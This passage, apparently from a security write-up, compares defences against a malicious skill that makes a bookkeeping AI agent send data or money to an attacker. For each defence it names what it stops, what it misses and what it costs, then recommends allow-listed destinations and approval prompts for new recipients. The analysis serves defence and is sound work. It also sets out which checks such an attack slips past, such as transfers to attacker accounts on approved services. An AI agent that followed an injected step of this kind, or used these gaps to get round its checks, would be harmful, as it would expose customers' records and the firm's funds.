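| Model-based scanner or program analysis | The step, if the scanner finds the transfer unjustified | The step, if it looks like normal invoicing | Many false alarms |
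| Pinned version | A registration step added in an update | A step present from the start, or instructions fetched from a server | Reviewing updates, and slower security fixes |
| Access per task | Loss of other customers' records | Loss of this customer's details | Setting access for each job |
| Secrets outside the context window | Theft of the accounting password | Loss of the customer's details | Extra setup |
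| Human approval | The submission, if the bookkeeper questions the recipient | A request that looks routine | Frequent interruptions |
| Allowed destinations | Submission to any service not on the list | A transfer to an attacker's account on an approved service | Adding each new service by hand |
| Fetch rule | A visit to the skill's address through the fetch tool | Requests through other tools | Some useful links won't open |

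For the skill as described, a list of allowed destinations is the most dependable protection, because it works even if a scanner, the model and the bookkeeper all fail to recognise the step as harmful. The firm could add an approval prompt that appears only when the agent tries to contact a new recipient. These prompts would be rare, and would cover the one decision that the agent's ordinary settings leave out. If the bookkeeper wrongly approved the service, granting access separately for each task would still limit the loss to one customer's details.
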